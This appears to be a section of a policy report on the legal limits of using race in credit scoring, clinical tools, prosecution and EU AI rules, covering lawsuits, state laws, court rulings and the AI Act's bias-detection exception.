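
### Lawsuits and the laws that remain

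Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the rule. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), two non-profit organisations and two fair lending consultancies filed the first case in Washington, DC, on 27 May. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures, and that the way its acting director was appointed also makes the rule invalid. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while both sides asked the judge to decide the case without a trial.

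The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. It challenges the end of disparate impact, the limits on special programmes, and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Even if the rule survives, it does not bind every court. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that applicants can still sue lenders and argue that the credit act covers disparate impact. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But applicants would first have to find out about the gap, and few can audit a lender's model.

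The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and other home loans. It does not cover most credit cards, car loans or personal loans, and lenders generally have no race data for those. Ending the effects test therefore matters most for the kinds of credit where disparities were already hardest to measure, which weakens the agency's assurance that other laws will limit the harm.

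State law fills some of the gap. On the day the federal rule came out, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists Illinois as another state that allows such claims. Massachusetts has already used its law against a race-blind model. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender whose model had considered the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones. The case resembles the experiment in which language models charged Howard graduates more, although a college's default rate can also affect applicants who did not attend a historically Black university.

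New Jersey's rules on disparate impact took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block them the following September. Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, quotes the association's lawyers calling the rules "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation". The association argues that the state pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. That conflict would be real if a lender could close a gap only by scoring people differently by race, but it is less clear when the lender can switch to another race-blind model that predicts about as well.

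### Clinical tools

Federal law does not ban race variables in medicine outright. A 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids healthcare providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models and paper flowcharts. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A hospital could keep the breast cancer model's race variable if it could show why the variable was needed.

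The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs. A hospital looking for race variables would have found the old kidney equation, but not the tool that used past spending as its label, because race was not one of that tool's inputs. The general ban on discrimination covers both tools, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for the second.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the same regulation that dealt with gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place. Enforcement of that section is uncertain because the federal government, which would investigate complaints, now opposes disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations under Title VI in December 2025.

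Patients have little room to bring such claims themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The patients who sued over lost transplant waiting time could avoid this limit because the old equation used race openly. A Black patient who missed extra help because of the spending tool would have a much weaker case, even though that tool also favoured white patients.

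### Equal protection after Students for Fair Admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A racial classification is lawful only if it serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored to it. The court found that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants because places were limited, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end date. It also criticised the racial categories as crude, since "Asian" covered both South and East Asians.

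The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, and Title VI holds private institutions that receive federal money to the same standard. Public hospitals, courts and most private hospitals therefore have to take the decision into account. Private lenders generally do not have to, but the credit act already forbids them from using race in a score.

The ruling most threatens the use of race as an input. A defender of the breast cancer model could argue that its purpose is measurable and that giving one woman a scan does not deprive another of one. That defence fails when treatments are scarce. During the Covid-19 pandemic, New York told doctors to count being non-white as a risk factor when drugs were short. Federal courts dismissed the resulting lawsuits because the plaintiffs had not shown that the policy harmed them, which left the constitutional question open. The legal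 scholar Sonja Starr has long argued that the Supreme Court does not accept statistical generalisations about a group, even those accurate on average, as a reason to treat its members differently. If she is right, a well-calibrated race variable could still be illegal.

Scholars disagree more about using race in training. Yang and Dobbie defended it before the ruling, as did Pauline Kim, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman has argued that the law allows some uses of race in an algorithm. Critics of disparate impact see a racial motive in the choice of formula. The CFPB cites Alison Somin, a lawyer who argues that agencies can't impose disparate-impact liability without clear permission from Congress. In 2024, a federal court in Louisiana drew on Scalia's reasoning when it ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency's disparate-impact requirements.

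Two cases suggest what courts might and might not allow. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. But the Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to every race. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at a Virginia high school. The school board wanted more diversity, but the people reading the applications did not know anyone's race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

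Replacing a model before using it resembles the kind of design the law permits. Overturning a model's decisions afterwards resembles New Haven's unlawful decision to discard the results of a firefighter promotion exam. Setting a separate threshold for each race is legally riskier than either, and Congress banned the practice for employment tests in 1991.

An audit is the easiest use of race to defend because it does not change anyone's score. Constitutional doubts begin when somebody acts on the results. The credits that restore waiting time to Black kidney patients are unusual because the network used race to decide who received something valuable. The court has accepted remedies for specific, identified discrimination, and the credits go only to patients whose own blood tests show that a race-based formula delayed them.

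### Race-blind charging in California

A 2022 California law applies race-blindness to prosecutors rather than software. A prosecutor first reads a redacted police report and records whether the case should be charged. The final decision follows a second review of all the evidence, including anything that reveals the suspect's race. If the decision changes between the two stages, the prosecutor has to record why. Prosecutors' offices can exclude some kinds of case, such as homicides and domestic violence.

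The final decision is therefore not race-blind, but researchers can use the first stage as a baseline to check whether prosecutors change their minds more often for one group after seeing everything. Because redaction still leaves clues to race, this comparison may be more useful than the blinding itself.

California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 also lets defendants use statistics to show that prosecutors in the county have charged people of the defendant's race more severely than others for similar conduct. They don't have to prove that anyone intended it. They do need records of race, which the prosecutor who first reviews a case must not see.

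### Europe's exception for detecting bias

European law creates the opposite problem, because a person may have a right to challenge a racial gap that nobody can measure. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids indirect discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate impact, in areas including jobs, healthcare and services to the public. But data protection law heavily restricts records of racial or ethnic origin.

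Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. They may process sensitive data, including race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also limit access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing the data is hard to reconcile with having a trusted third party hold race data and run the tests.

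The exception removes one obstacle to an audit, but it does not require people to state their race, and companies that never collected the data will still lack it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, where necessary and proportionate. A bank that buys its scoring model from a supplier could then check the model's results for its own customers.
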